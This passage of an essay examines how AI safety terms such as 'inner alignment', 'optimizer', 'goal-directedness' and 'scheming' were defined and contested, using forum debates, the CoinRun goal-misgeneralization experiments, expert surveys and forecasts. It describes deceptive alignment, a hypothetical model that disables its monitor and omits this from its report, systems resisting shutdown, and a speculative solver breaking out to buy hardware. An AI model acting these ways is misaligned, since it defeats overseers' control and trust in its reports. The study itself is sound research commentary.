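The word appears in the names of a newsletter, a forum, and teams and jobs at large companies. *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces almost all current use, including at OpenAI and DeepMind, at least partly to MIRI. This shows that a small group's term reached the organisations that build AI, but it's weaker evidence that the term spread because it was loosely defined. Christiano renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" between 2016 and 2018 and kept writing about much the same problem, so at least one venue for this work existed without the word.

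Christiano and Jan Leike were both on the large team that wrote the InstructGPT paper. Each had already published a definition of alignment, Leike in the 2018 paper on agent alignment that he helped write. The InstructGPT paper used "aligned" more loosely than Christiano did, since his definition doesn't count an honest mistake as misalignment. The difference evidently did not keep them from building the model together, but they worked at the same company and might have done the same if they had called their goal "helpfulness".

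Anthropic's early work on chatbots is a clearer case of loose terms saving effort. Its researchers said that an aligned model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Kirk and colleagues quote them as saying that their aim was to find out whether their training techniques worked, not to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let the people rating the answers interpret these terms. This let them test the method without first settling what counts as harm, but it creates problems for anyone who uses the data later. Kirk and colleagues note that some widely used datasets of this sort don't record who the raters were, which makes it hard to tell whose idea of harm a model has learned.

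A shared word can also lead researchers to reuse a method in a new setting without checking that it fits. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 32 papers that define alignment as keeping a model within safety constraints, where "safety" covers topics from AI governance to bias. These papers usually test whether a model refuses a set of harmful requests. Such sets are easy to reuse, and according to the review, researchers often do so without asking whether the standards suit another population. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that some never define value alignment, so readers can't tell how they relate to other work.

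Grants or joint statements would be better evidence that the word is useful if their records showed that people who meant different things by "alignment" had agreed to them and then worked together. Even many signatures would not be enough, since people can sign the same statement for incompatible reasons.

### A boundary object in some places

Star required a boundary object to arise from work that groups do together, and required the groups to move between a loose shared version and their own stricter ones. "Alignment" comes closest to meeting both conditions inside companies that train language models, where people with different worries work on the same system. They have strict versions, such as Christiano's definition or the written instructions for raters, and they return to the loose word when they describe the result. Published papers don't show how they moved between the two, so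 this reading is plausible but not established. The model and the data may also have helped them work together more than the word did, as the specimens did at Berkeley.

The researchers around MIRI and Christiano meet the second condition better than the first. They say "intent alignment" when the difference matters and "alignment" when it doesn't. They read and answer one another, which is how they discovered they had meant different things. But much of that exchange was debate about separate projects.

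"Alignment" is mostly an umbrella term covering both people who fear AI takeover and people who study social harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined the two communities in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* and, according to Jha and colleagues, found that each cites mainly its own members. Some social researchers avoid the word altogether. Like "ethics", the label tells an outsider roughly what sort of problem a person studies, but the two communities work together too little for it to be a boundary object. Jha and colleagues propose giving them separate reviewers at conferences. This would get their papers more expert readers, but it would also give the two groups less opportunity to learn what the other means.

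In law, the word does not yet have strict definitions or a body of shared work built on it. According to Jha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and to testing models with appropriate tools, but does not distinguish between the ideals that "alignment" can refer to. An auditor applying that phrase must choose one of them, and the company under audit may have prepared for another.

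## The record of "inner alignment", "optimizer" and "goal-directedness"

"Alignment" spread before its users had agreed on what it meant, but "inner alignment" started with a written definition and a glossary. Its record is therefore a fair test of whether defining a term early keeps it from becoming loose. Within six months, people were using "inner alignment" in two ways.

### Two meanings in one paper

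Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well on a measure they chose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if the resulting network was itself an optimizer. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

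They called a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimizer. Its developers train it on a base objective, but it chooses between options using a mesa-objective, which may be different. Evolution, for example, selects organisms for passing on their genes, but people make plans to get other things they want and sometimes decide not to have children. Inner alignment was the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and outer alignment was the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the developers want.

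Hubinger and colleagues took care over these words. They hoped to replace an earlier term, "optimization daemons", because it made software sound like a person. They also warned readers against a likely misunderstanding of "mesa-optimizer" and added a glossary, which Daniel Filan praised when he interviewed Hubinger for the podcast AXRP (2021).

But they also described the danger more loosely. A network might competently pursue the wrong thing in a situation unlike its training: "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They imagined a network that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may go to the door or to the red objects. A network could fail this way without searching through plans, if it simply had a habit of heading towards red.

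Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, developed this looser description in *2-D Robustness* (2019). He distinguished a system that breaks down in a new situation from one that stays competent but pursues the wrong objective. The second seemed more dangerous to him because a sufficiently capable system might hinder attempts to shut it down. He still wrote about mesa-optimizers, but others could use his distinction without knowing whether a system searched internally.

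### From the first objection to separate terms

On 14 December 2019 a researcher complained on the Alignment Forum that the definition of a mesa-optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization" was too narrow. It seemed to exclude humans, the paper's main example, because people rarely score a list of options against an explicit objective. It also excluded some cases that the researcher considered legitimate inner alignment failures. The paper's definition of such a failure required a mesa-optimizer, so the researcher was already using "inner alignment" in a second, broader sense.

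One of the paper's co-authors largely agreed. He separated the claim that advanced systems will be optimizers from the claim that their goals will differ from the ones used to train them. He was happy to give up the first, and admitted that he often used "mesa-optimiser" more broadly than the paper's strict sense. He wanted a name for the second claim alone and thought "inner alignment" might work.

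In February 2020 someone asked on the forum how inner alignment differed from robustness to unfamiliar inputs. One reply gave the paper's definition, then said it was also fairly reasonable to think of inner alignment as the difference between failing through incompetence and competently pursuing the wrong aim.

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) gave the two uses of "inner alignment" separate names on 9 November, seventeen months after *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Hubinger noted that people used the term both for a general failure, in which the objective a system appears to pursue stops matching its training objective in new situations, and for the specific gap between a mesa-optimizer's objective and its training objective. He kept "inner alignment" for the specific gap and called the absence of the general failure "objective robustness". He used "capability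 robustness" to mean that a system pursues its apparent objective well in new situations.

Readers had trouble with the new definitions. One reader pointed out that two of the definitions relied on each other, and Hubinger rewrote one. Another found the definitions confusing and wanted them stated mathematically, at least for a very simple case. A third was glad to have them but usually used the terms differently, and didn't expect a clear line between failures of capability and failures of objective.

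The clarification also gave "intent alignment" a second meaning. Christiano had used it for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. Hubinger used it for an AI whose apparent objective, pursued perfectly, would not lead it to do anything people would judge bad. An AI that tries to help its operator commit a crime is intent aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Hubinger's.

### What happened in CoinRun

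In the simple video game CoinRun, the player's character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it by trial and error. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After practising on 100,000 different levels, the network could reliably reach the coin.

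They then tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. It still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Moving right had always led to the coin during training, so the network could earn the same points by learning either to move right or to get the coin.

A character that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by checking when a character would have touched an invisible coin. The trained network missed the visible coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have had some effect on its behavior.

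They also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the network learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

The network might have learned to head for the wall beside the coin, rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

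But the network also had a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was at the wall, before it went through, and seeing the coin made no clear difference to them. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, and it isn't obvious which substitute "the network's objective" refers to.

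### Whether CoinRun was an inner alignment failure

If inner alignment covers any wrongly learned goal, CoinRun is a clear example of inner alignment failure. The developers rewarded the network for reaching the coin, but it learned to do something else competently.

If the term requires internal search, we also need to know how the network chose its moves. Suppose two networks both run past the coin. One predicts where various sequences of moves would take the character and picks the sequence that ends furthest to the right. The other has learned to press "right" unless an obstacle is ahead, in which case it jumps. They could play identically, but only the first is a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues studied the moves and the critic's estimates, and neither shows whether the network was comparing plans. They said that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

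Hubinger's four terms therefore give different verdicts on the same network.

| Term | Question it asks | CoinRun network |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would a system that earned a perfect score do what the developers want? | Yes, if they want it to collect the coin |
| Capability robustness | Does the system pursue its apparent objective well in new levels? | Yes |
| Objective robustness | Does its apparent objective still match the training objective in new levels? | No |
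| Inner alignment, narrow sense | If the system searches internally, is it searching for what the developers rewarded? | Unknown, because the experiment doesn't show whether it searches |

One researcher could cite CoinRun as a demonstration of inner misalignment while another said that nobody had demonstrated it yet, and both would be right by their own definitions. The second might argue, as does an undated comment on Hubinger's *FLI AI Alignment Podcast* discussion of the subject, that the existence of good empirical examples is questionable because we don't know whether current models optimize internally.

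*Levels of Goals and Alignment*, another undated post, describes such conversations going wrong. Its writer heard about examples of inner misalignment, wondered how anyone had established that a mesa-optimizer was present, and realized only much later that "we were never on the same page at all". This hidden disagreement confused the person who knew the original definition.

The two meanings also suggest different remedies. If a network searches for plans that score well on an objective, researchers might hope to find that objective inside the network and check it before anyone uses the system. If the network has only learned habits, it may contain no such objective. Varying the coin's position works in either case, but the developers have to realise that the position matters.

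People can investigate whether a network searches. One researcher who had studied the internals of maze-solving networks later wrote that he did not think a network represented and optimized a reward internally, and he offered to bet on how those networks worked.

### How "goal misgeneralization" got its name

On 23 June 2021, members of the CoinRun team posted their results on the Alignment Forum, along with a separate essay on what to call them. They used "objective robustness" because many readers associated "inner alignment" with internal search and might have thought the experiment proved more than it did. They added that their work did demonstrate inner misalignment in the broad sense of the term. Readers who held either definition could therefore tell what the team was claiming.

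They had doubts about Hubinger's terms too. He had defined a system's apparent objective, roughly, as the objective a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour. If the observer assumes that the system always does what best serves its objective, and a character falls into the first pit in every level, the observer must conclude that the character's objective is to fall into pits. The character then never fails at its objective, so every failure of capability counts as a failure of objective. The observer could avoid this by treating some of the character's actions as mistakes, but would need a way to tell a mistake from a strange preference.

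The essay described an alternative suggested by Rohin Shah, a researcher who had long preferred the broader reading. His approach was to check whether training produces the behaviour we want in the training situations, and then whether the model avoids catastrophe in all others, rather than to start from the model's objective. This also changed the meaning of "outer alignment". Shah's version required a training objective only to encourage good behaviour in the training situations, while Hubinger's required it to lead to good behaviour in a system that learned it perfectly. People who agreed to separate inner from outer alignment could therefore still disagree about where one ended and the other began.

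One reader wanted "inner alignment" to cover all these failures and "mesa optimization failures" to name the special case, the reverse of Hubinger's proposal. A month later, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) proposed redefining intent alignment in terms of the mesa-objective, and provisionally named the extra condition this required "inner robustness".

Langosco and colleagues replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", a term Shah had proposed, before the CoinRun paper appeared at a large machine learning conference in 2022. They wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, where developers reward the wrong thing, and to keep the field from having two names for one phenomenon. Shah and colleagues published their own account of goal misgeneralization the same year. Their definition doesn't require the system to learn from rewards or search internally.

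Other researchers could then work on the problem without settling the older dispute. *CoinRun* (2023) uses the experiment as a test and claims that its method passes. With this method, the agent keeps learning in levels where the coin is in a new place, without any reward information from them.

People still disagreed about what "inner alignment" meant after the new term was introduced. Forum members published further attempts to clarify it in May and July 2022. One person who preferred the narrow meaning said that prominent people were using the broad one and that it might be too late to stop them. Something similar happened in genetics, where biologists adopted precise terms such as "exon" but kept using "gene".

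### What the confusion cost

The argument that loose terms delayed research starts with a gap of 20 months between the proposal of an experiment and its first results. On 23 September 2019, Hubinger suggested a test in which a network learns to solve mazes, and Langosco and colleagues reported the first results from it in May 2021. That is a long time for an experiment in which each training run takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

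The delay, though, seems more likely to have come from a lack of people with time to do the work than from the lack of a definition. There is no sign that anyone was waiting for one. The team met through AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for such projects, and two of its members had independently thought of demonstrating the failure. Once they started, they could count how often the character missed the coin whatever they called the result, much as Morgan could count his flies without knowing what a gene was.

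The loose meaning may even have helped. Three days after Hubinger's suggestion, another researcher proposed a maze in which an agent earns points for opening chests, each of which needs a key. The researcher said the maze would show "mesa misalignment", which requires internal search. By December, the same researcher had pointed out that a network could fail this test without internal search, just by going to the nearest key. Trying to design an example had exposed the problem with the definition in under three months.

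Langosco and colleagues later built this maze as well. They trained a network on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then gave it mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

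Another of their experiments closely resembles the imaginary red-door example from 2019. They trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. A strict reader of the 2019 definition might never have run these tests, because none of them can show that a network searches.

In their acknowledgements, Langosco and colleagues thank both Shah and Hubinger for guidance throughout the project, so two people who used "inner alignment" differently helped with the same experiments. Like the physicists at the Radiation Laboratory, Shah and Hubinger knew that they differed.

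The strongest claim that work went in the wrong direction comes from Alex Turner. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises his argument against a common strategy, which is to express what people want very precisely as a training score, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that score. He argues that each step includes either a serious difficulty researchers could avoid or an assumption they don't need. One might compare this to a parent who wants an honest child, and who doesn't need to define honesty perfectly or make the child care only about that definition.

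If Turner is right, people may have spent years on an unnecessarily hard version of the problem. But they could have made this mistake with perfectly clear definitions, because the mistake is in how they divided the problem. The complaint from December 2019 was also about what a fairly precise framework would lead people to work on. Its writer feared that the paper's definition would steer researchers towards extracting an explicit objective from networks that might not have one.

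The record does show smaller problems from the loose definitions, including several rounds of clarification and at least one confused newcomer. We don't know how many other people gave up, or used a result that didn't support their claim.

### "Optimizer" and the program that only solves problems

Joar Skalse's *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* (2019) appeared within three months of the paper he had written with Hubinger and others. He pointed out that people call a system an optimizer if it solves a formal problem, such as finding the largest value of a function under certain limits, but also if it reliably pushes its surroundings towards some state, as humans do.

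A system can be an optimizer without being goal-directed, and the reverse is also true. A program that calculates the most profitable way to load a lorry searches for the best answer, but it doesn't do anything to the lorry. A very simple game-playing agent can steer the game towards a high score without searching, by looking up each move in a table it has built from experience. By the 2019 paper's definition, only the loading program is an optimizer.

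Skalse says the authors knew about this distinction when they wrote the paper. His examples of confusion came from older work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers an AI built as a tool that only answers questions. As Skalse reads him, Bostrom observes that a powerful tool would search very effectively for ways to improve its own calculations, and concludes that it might start pursuing goals in the world. Skalse thought this moved from one sense of "optimizer" to the other without explanation.

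Readers then tried to supply one. Hubinger replied that a solver would not usually turn itself into something that acts on the world, but that training could change it from outside. Another reader imagined a program that looks for the fastest way to get an answer. The fastest way might be to make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, reach a nearby router, break into a bank account and order more hardware. As a precaution, the same reader suggested judging each method by a fixed formula for estimating speed instead of by how fast it actually gives the answer.

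This exchange is good evidence that separating the senses of a word helps. The argument had relied on an unstated step, and within one discussion people proposed ways the step could happen and a design that might block one of them. The participants still disagreed. One critic maintained that every solver acts on its surroundings, because it runs on a physical computer, and that Bostrom had not confused anything. Others answered that heating a room slightly is different from systematically bringing about some state of it.

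Researchers didn't agree on a vocabulary either. Skalse suggested "consequentialist" or "goal-directed" for a system that steers its surroundings. Hubinger preferred "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own actions, because he generally found definitions based on mechanisms more useful than ones based on behaviour. In 2019, Abram Demski had distinguished selection (searching through candidates for a good one) from control (steering events as they happen). He thought his distinction was the same as Skalse's, though perhaps a little broader.

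Demski also described how the mix-up can waste work. Engineers may design a control method, such as one for guiding a robot across a room, and test it in a simulation, where they can try one move, see what happens, then go back and try another. People then "improve" the method in ways that depend on going back, which a robot on a real floor can't do. This account of misdirected research is believable, but it would take named projects to show how common the problem is.

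His terms later helped someone state the limits of an argument. *Gradient Descent Doesn't Select for Inner Search* disputes the idea that training favours networks that search because a short program that searches for a good policy can replace a long list of rules. It argues that searching uses computing power and memory the network could have used to run a better policy, and that training doesn't favour short programs strongly enough to make up for this. The post restricts its conclusion to search, since training might still favour networks that exercise control. Without that restriction, a reader could easily have read the post as arguing that trained networks won't pursue goals.

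"Optimizer" had been ambiguous for at least five years before Skalse wrote about it. People may have built further arguments on the unexplained step in that time, but he names only two texts that seem to switch between the word's meanings, and neither is a research project that failed as a result.

### "Goal-directedness" and a way to measure it

Some researchers used "goal-directed" to avoid saying that a system searches. Shah wrote about goal-directed behaviour in 2018, a year before the paper on learned optimization. In 2019, Skalse suggested the term as a replacement for one sense of "optimizer". By 2021 there was enough writing on the subject for Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman to publish a review of it.

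"Goal-directedness" has two meanings, split in a similar way to those of "inner alignment" and "optimizer". On one view, a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having a goal, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. On the other view, goals are part of how a system works, and scientists can look for them, as neuroscientists study motivation in the brain.

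The first view needs some restriction, because we can describe anything as having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues noted that even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Describing the cap this way doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues used an existing method to turn the first view into a calculation that compares two explanations of a path through a grid. In one, an "agent" produced the path while trying to reach one of the squares. In the other, a "device" produced it by following fixed rules, which choose each move from what is directly in front of it. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable and the score is still low, the system has misgeneralized its goal.

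They tested this on artificial paths in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Some paths went straight to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, as the CoinRun character did. Other paths wandered at random unless they happened to cross a familiar route. The calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent had produced the first kind and about 7 per cent for the second, as it should have.

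This answers the objection about the character that falls into pits, at least in principle. An observer no longer has to invent a goal for every failure, because "no goal" is an available explanation. However, Langosco and colleagues wrote the rules that generated the paths. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems, and they did not use it on the network that played CoinRun. The method also can't satisfy someone who holds the second view, since a clever set of habits could produce the same path as a search.

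There is little reason to think the open meaning of "goal-directed" delayed this work. David Krueger, who joined the team after the first version of the paper, proposed the calculation, and the others could try it without first agreeing on one meaning of the word. They had to choose a meaning only for the calculation itself, and they stated their choice. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation it requires.

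### "Scheming"

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues also described "deceptive alignment", in which a mesa-optimizer performs well on the training objective only as a means to another end. A year later Hubinger clarified that this was an inner alignment problem only if deception requires internal search, and was otherwise a failure of objective robustness. The question became more practical once people could test language models for behaviour that looked deceptive.

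In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, criticised such tests in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They define "scheming" as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and compare research on it to attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and did not work out a strong theory of what they were testing. They want research on scheming to avoid these mistakes.

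Only the complaint about theory is mainly about the word's meaning. Researchers who agreed on a definition could still publish one striking conversation out of a thousand, or attribute cunning to a model that was copying a story from its training data. Better definitions would help with these problems only if they also specified what to count.

Summerfield and colleagues' definition of scheming, as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, shows how much there is to specify. Suppose testers tell a model to finish a task at all costs, and it disables a monitoring program without mentioning this in its report. To show that it acted covertly, the testers need to know that it left this out to hide it, not because nobody asked. To show that it acted strategically, they could check whether it hides more when hiding would help it finish the task. It is harder to say whether its goal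 was misaligned, because the testers gave it that goal. People who use "scheming" for any hidden rule-breaking will count this case, but those who require the model to have a goal of its own will not.

People who run such tests could reasonably answer that they can't wait for a complete theory. If a model disables its monitoring, its developers need to know, whatever the right word for that is. The record of "inner alignment" gives this reply some support, since researchers proposed the first tests without settling what they would show.

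It also supports part of the criticism. Langosco and colleagues made a tempting description of their network's behaviour much more informative by calculating how often a character would hit the coin by accident, changing the training levels and making the wall passable. Testers could study scheming in a similar way by varying the instruction to finish at all costs, varying how much the model gains by hiding what it did, and asking it directly what happened. If they reported each result separately, readers with different definitions of scheming could all use them.

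## Surveys, experiments and debates: do people notice, and does clarity settle the dispute?

Testers will report each result separately only if they suspect that their readers use different definitions. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to check whether people suspect this. They can also specify a word's meaning and measure how much disagreement remains.

### How much agreement people expect

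In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how many different ideas people have of the same common word. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half the participants judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, and said which of each pair was more similar to the target. They went through the pairs twice, and each time they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

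People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort people into groups that answered alike. The model adds a group only if doing so predicts people's answers much better. It found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

A sample will miss some rare groups. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method from ecologists, who can estimate how many species they have missed from the number they saw only once or twice. In its simplest form, the estimate is

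total = groups found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Here n is the number of people, f₁ the number of groups with one member, and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14 groups. A refined version of this formula gave estimates of up to about 50 groups in the whole population for some words.

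In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 descriptions, such as "smart", applied to an animal or a politician. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided over whether seals are graceful. The number of groups for each word was similar to that in the first experiment.

People who disagree about whether a seal is graceful will still point to the same animal, so these groups are unlike the two separate meanings of "bank". As with Davidson's point about translation, we can say either that these people mean different things by "seal" or that they have different opinions about seals. They may also differ over what "graceful" means, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on conceptual differences between speakers, argues that people can coordinate without agreeing on concepts. So the experiment doesn't measure how often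 everyday words mislead people.

Participants guessed that about two thirds of people agreed with them, almost regardless of how many did. They guessed higher only for the most popular answers. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared thought they were in the majority.

On average, people probably overestimated how many others agreed with them by only a modest amount. Marti and colleagues report that two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree, with figures as low as 33 per cent for some words. These can't be simple rates of agreement, because when a question has two possible answers, random pairs agree at least about half the time however opinion is divided. For example, if 80 per cent of people choose the penguin, two people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People who guess two thirds are therefore too high by less than 20 percentage points on average.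 But the error is largest for people whose answers few others share, and that is when a warning would be most useful.

The reader in the earlier model had the same problem. She misread another group's paper but felt as confident as an insider. Researchers may do better than strangers answering questions about finches, because colleagues can correct them, but most of the colleagues they talk to are likely to share their training, so they may also do worse.

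### Biologists and "gene"

Some philosophers and historians have argued that biologists in different fields still think of genes differently. According to Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004), they also argued that these differences affect how biologists do research and how outsiders interpret it. Stotz and colleagues tested some of these ideas in *How biologists conceptualize genes* by giving a questionnaire to biological scientists at the University of Sydney. The University of Pittsburgh dates the study to 1999–2000.

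A draft by Stotz (1999), *Representing the role of genes in development*, shows how the questionnaire worked. Scientists had to give their field, with options including genetics, ecology, microbiology and plant breeding. For several later questions, they had to mark every answer they agreed with and then choose the best one.

Asking for both was a good idea. Suppose a geneticist and an ecologist both accept two descriptions of a gene but prefer different ones. If they could give only their favourite, they would appear to disagree. Their full answers show that each recognises the other's description, and someone who recognises both is much more likely to notice when a colleague uses "gene" in the sense they like less.

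The results gave "tentative support" to some of the predicted differences between fields. In *Genes*, Stotz and Griffiths explain that they wanted to map the variation in the concept and explore its causes and effects, not to find a correct definition. One university is a narrow base for claims about biology in general. The questionnaire also covered only the scientists' own views, so it can't show whether they knew that colleagues in other departments thought differently. Stotz and colleagues could have found out by adding Marti and colleagues' question about how many people out of 100 would agree.

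### AI experts and the vocabulary of AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety research. One was "the AI alignment problem". Another was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. The third was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The last was "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

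Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded.

| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field puts this more strongly in the abstract, writing that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Experts were also unfamiliar with some terms from ordinary machine learning. For example, 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

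Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger more because they don't know the research than because they reject its premises. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5 per cent of the variation). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. These results don't show that learning the vocabulary makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to learn it. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and were worried, but there were probably only seven of them, since every average Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths.

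Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each person one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction or human-level AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not clearly enough to attribute the change to the texts. Each text took less than five minutes to read, so this was a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds.

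People can hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most of the experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. People who know a term may also understand it differently. "AI alignment" was the most familiar of the four terms, but Field didn't ask what people took it to mean, so someone who trains chatbots to follow instructions and someone who studies AI takeover could both have ticked "Know it well".

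The survey does contain signs of hidden disagreement. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about "catastrophic risks", which Field counts as a consensus. But when he asked for the biggest misconception about such risks, one person wrote that they come from "slow structural harms to society" such as fake news and inequality, not from rogue AI. Another thought the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. A third complained that people rule catastrophe out as impossible. Field published only some of these comments, without each writer's other answers, so we can't tell how many of the 77 per cent agreed with the same claim.

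### How far a definition can move an answer

Field did define artificial general intelligence (AGI) for participants, as AI better at research in science and technology than the best human scientists. He notes that earlier surveys found forecasts to be sensitive to the definition used. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, gives some idea of how much the definition matters, because it has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one.

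The weaker Metaculus question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A system counted as AGI if it could do four things that a typical college graduate finds easy: pass a fairly undemanding conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in sentences that require common sense, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game. An old Metaculus forecast for "AGI" may therefore be a forecast for what the site now calls a weakly general system.

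Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists the stronger question's more demanding conditions. They include a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine, and an average of at least 90 per cent on exam questions from many subjects. The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model Ferrari.

In July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker question and October 2032 for the stronger one. They have since moved to 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, according to Metaculus. If one person says AGI will arrive in 2027 and another says 2030, they may both agree with both median forecasts and differ only in which system they call AGI.

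The effect of the definition changes over time. In late October 2025, the medians on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) were 17 October 2027 and June 2033, a difference of five years and eight months. By July 2026 the difference had fallen to about four years and two months, and it is now a little over three years. So we can't convert one kind of forecast into the other by adding a fixed number of years.

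Forecasts are also quite uncertain when the definition stays the same. The middle half of the forecast for the stronger question runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a range of more than eight years. This range combines differences between forecasters with each forecaster's own doubts, but it is more than twice the current gap between the two medians.

Metaculus can use precise conditions to decide when to close a question, but people need not care about the answer. Someone who thinks AGI means a machine that could do most people's jobs might accept that a system has assembled the Ferrari and still say AGI has not arrived.

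### Two months of careful argument

People who discuss the dangers of AI often quote their "P(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that definitions of doom vary and may include extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Two people with very different numbers might therefore just be estimating different things.

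In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute studied a group to whom this explanation did not apply. The institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022 in which the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the arguments.

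For the new study, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100.

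Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum and in video calls. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's views before looking for cruxes together. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that events would settle by about 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, got quick forecasts on 33, and chose four for closer study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

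| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small changes in forecasts seem to have had little to do with the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

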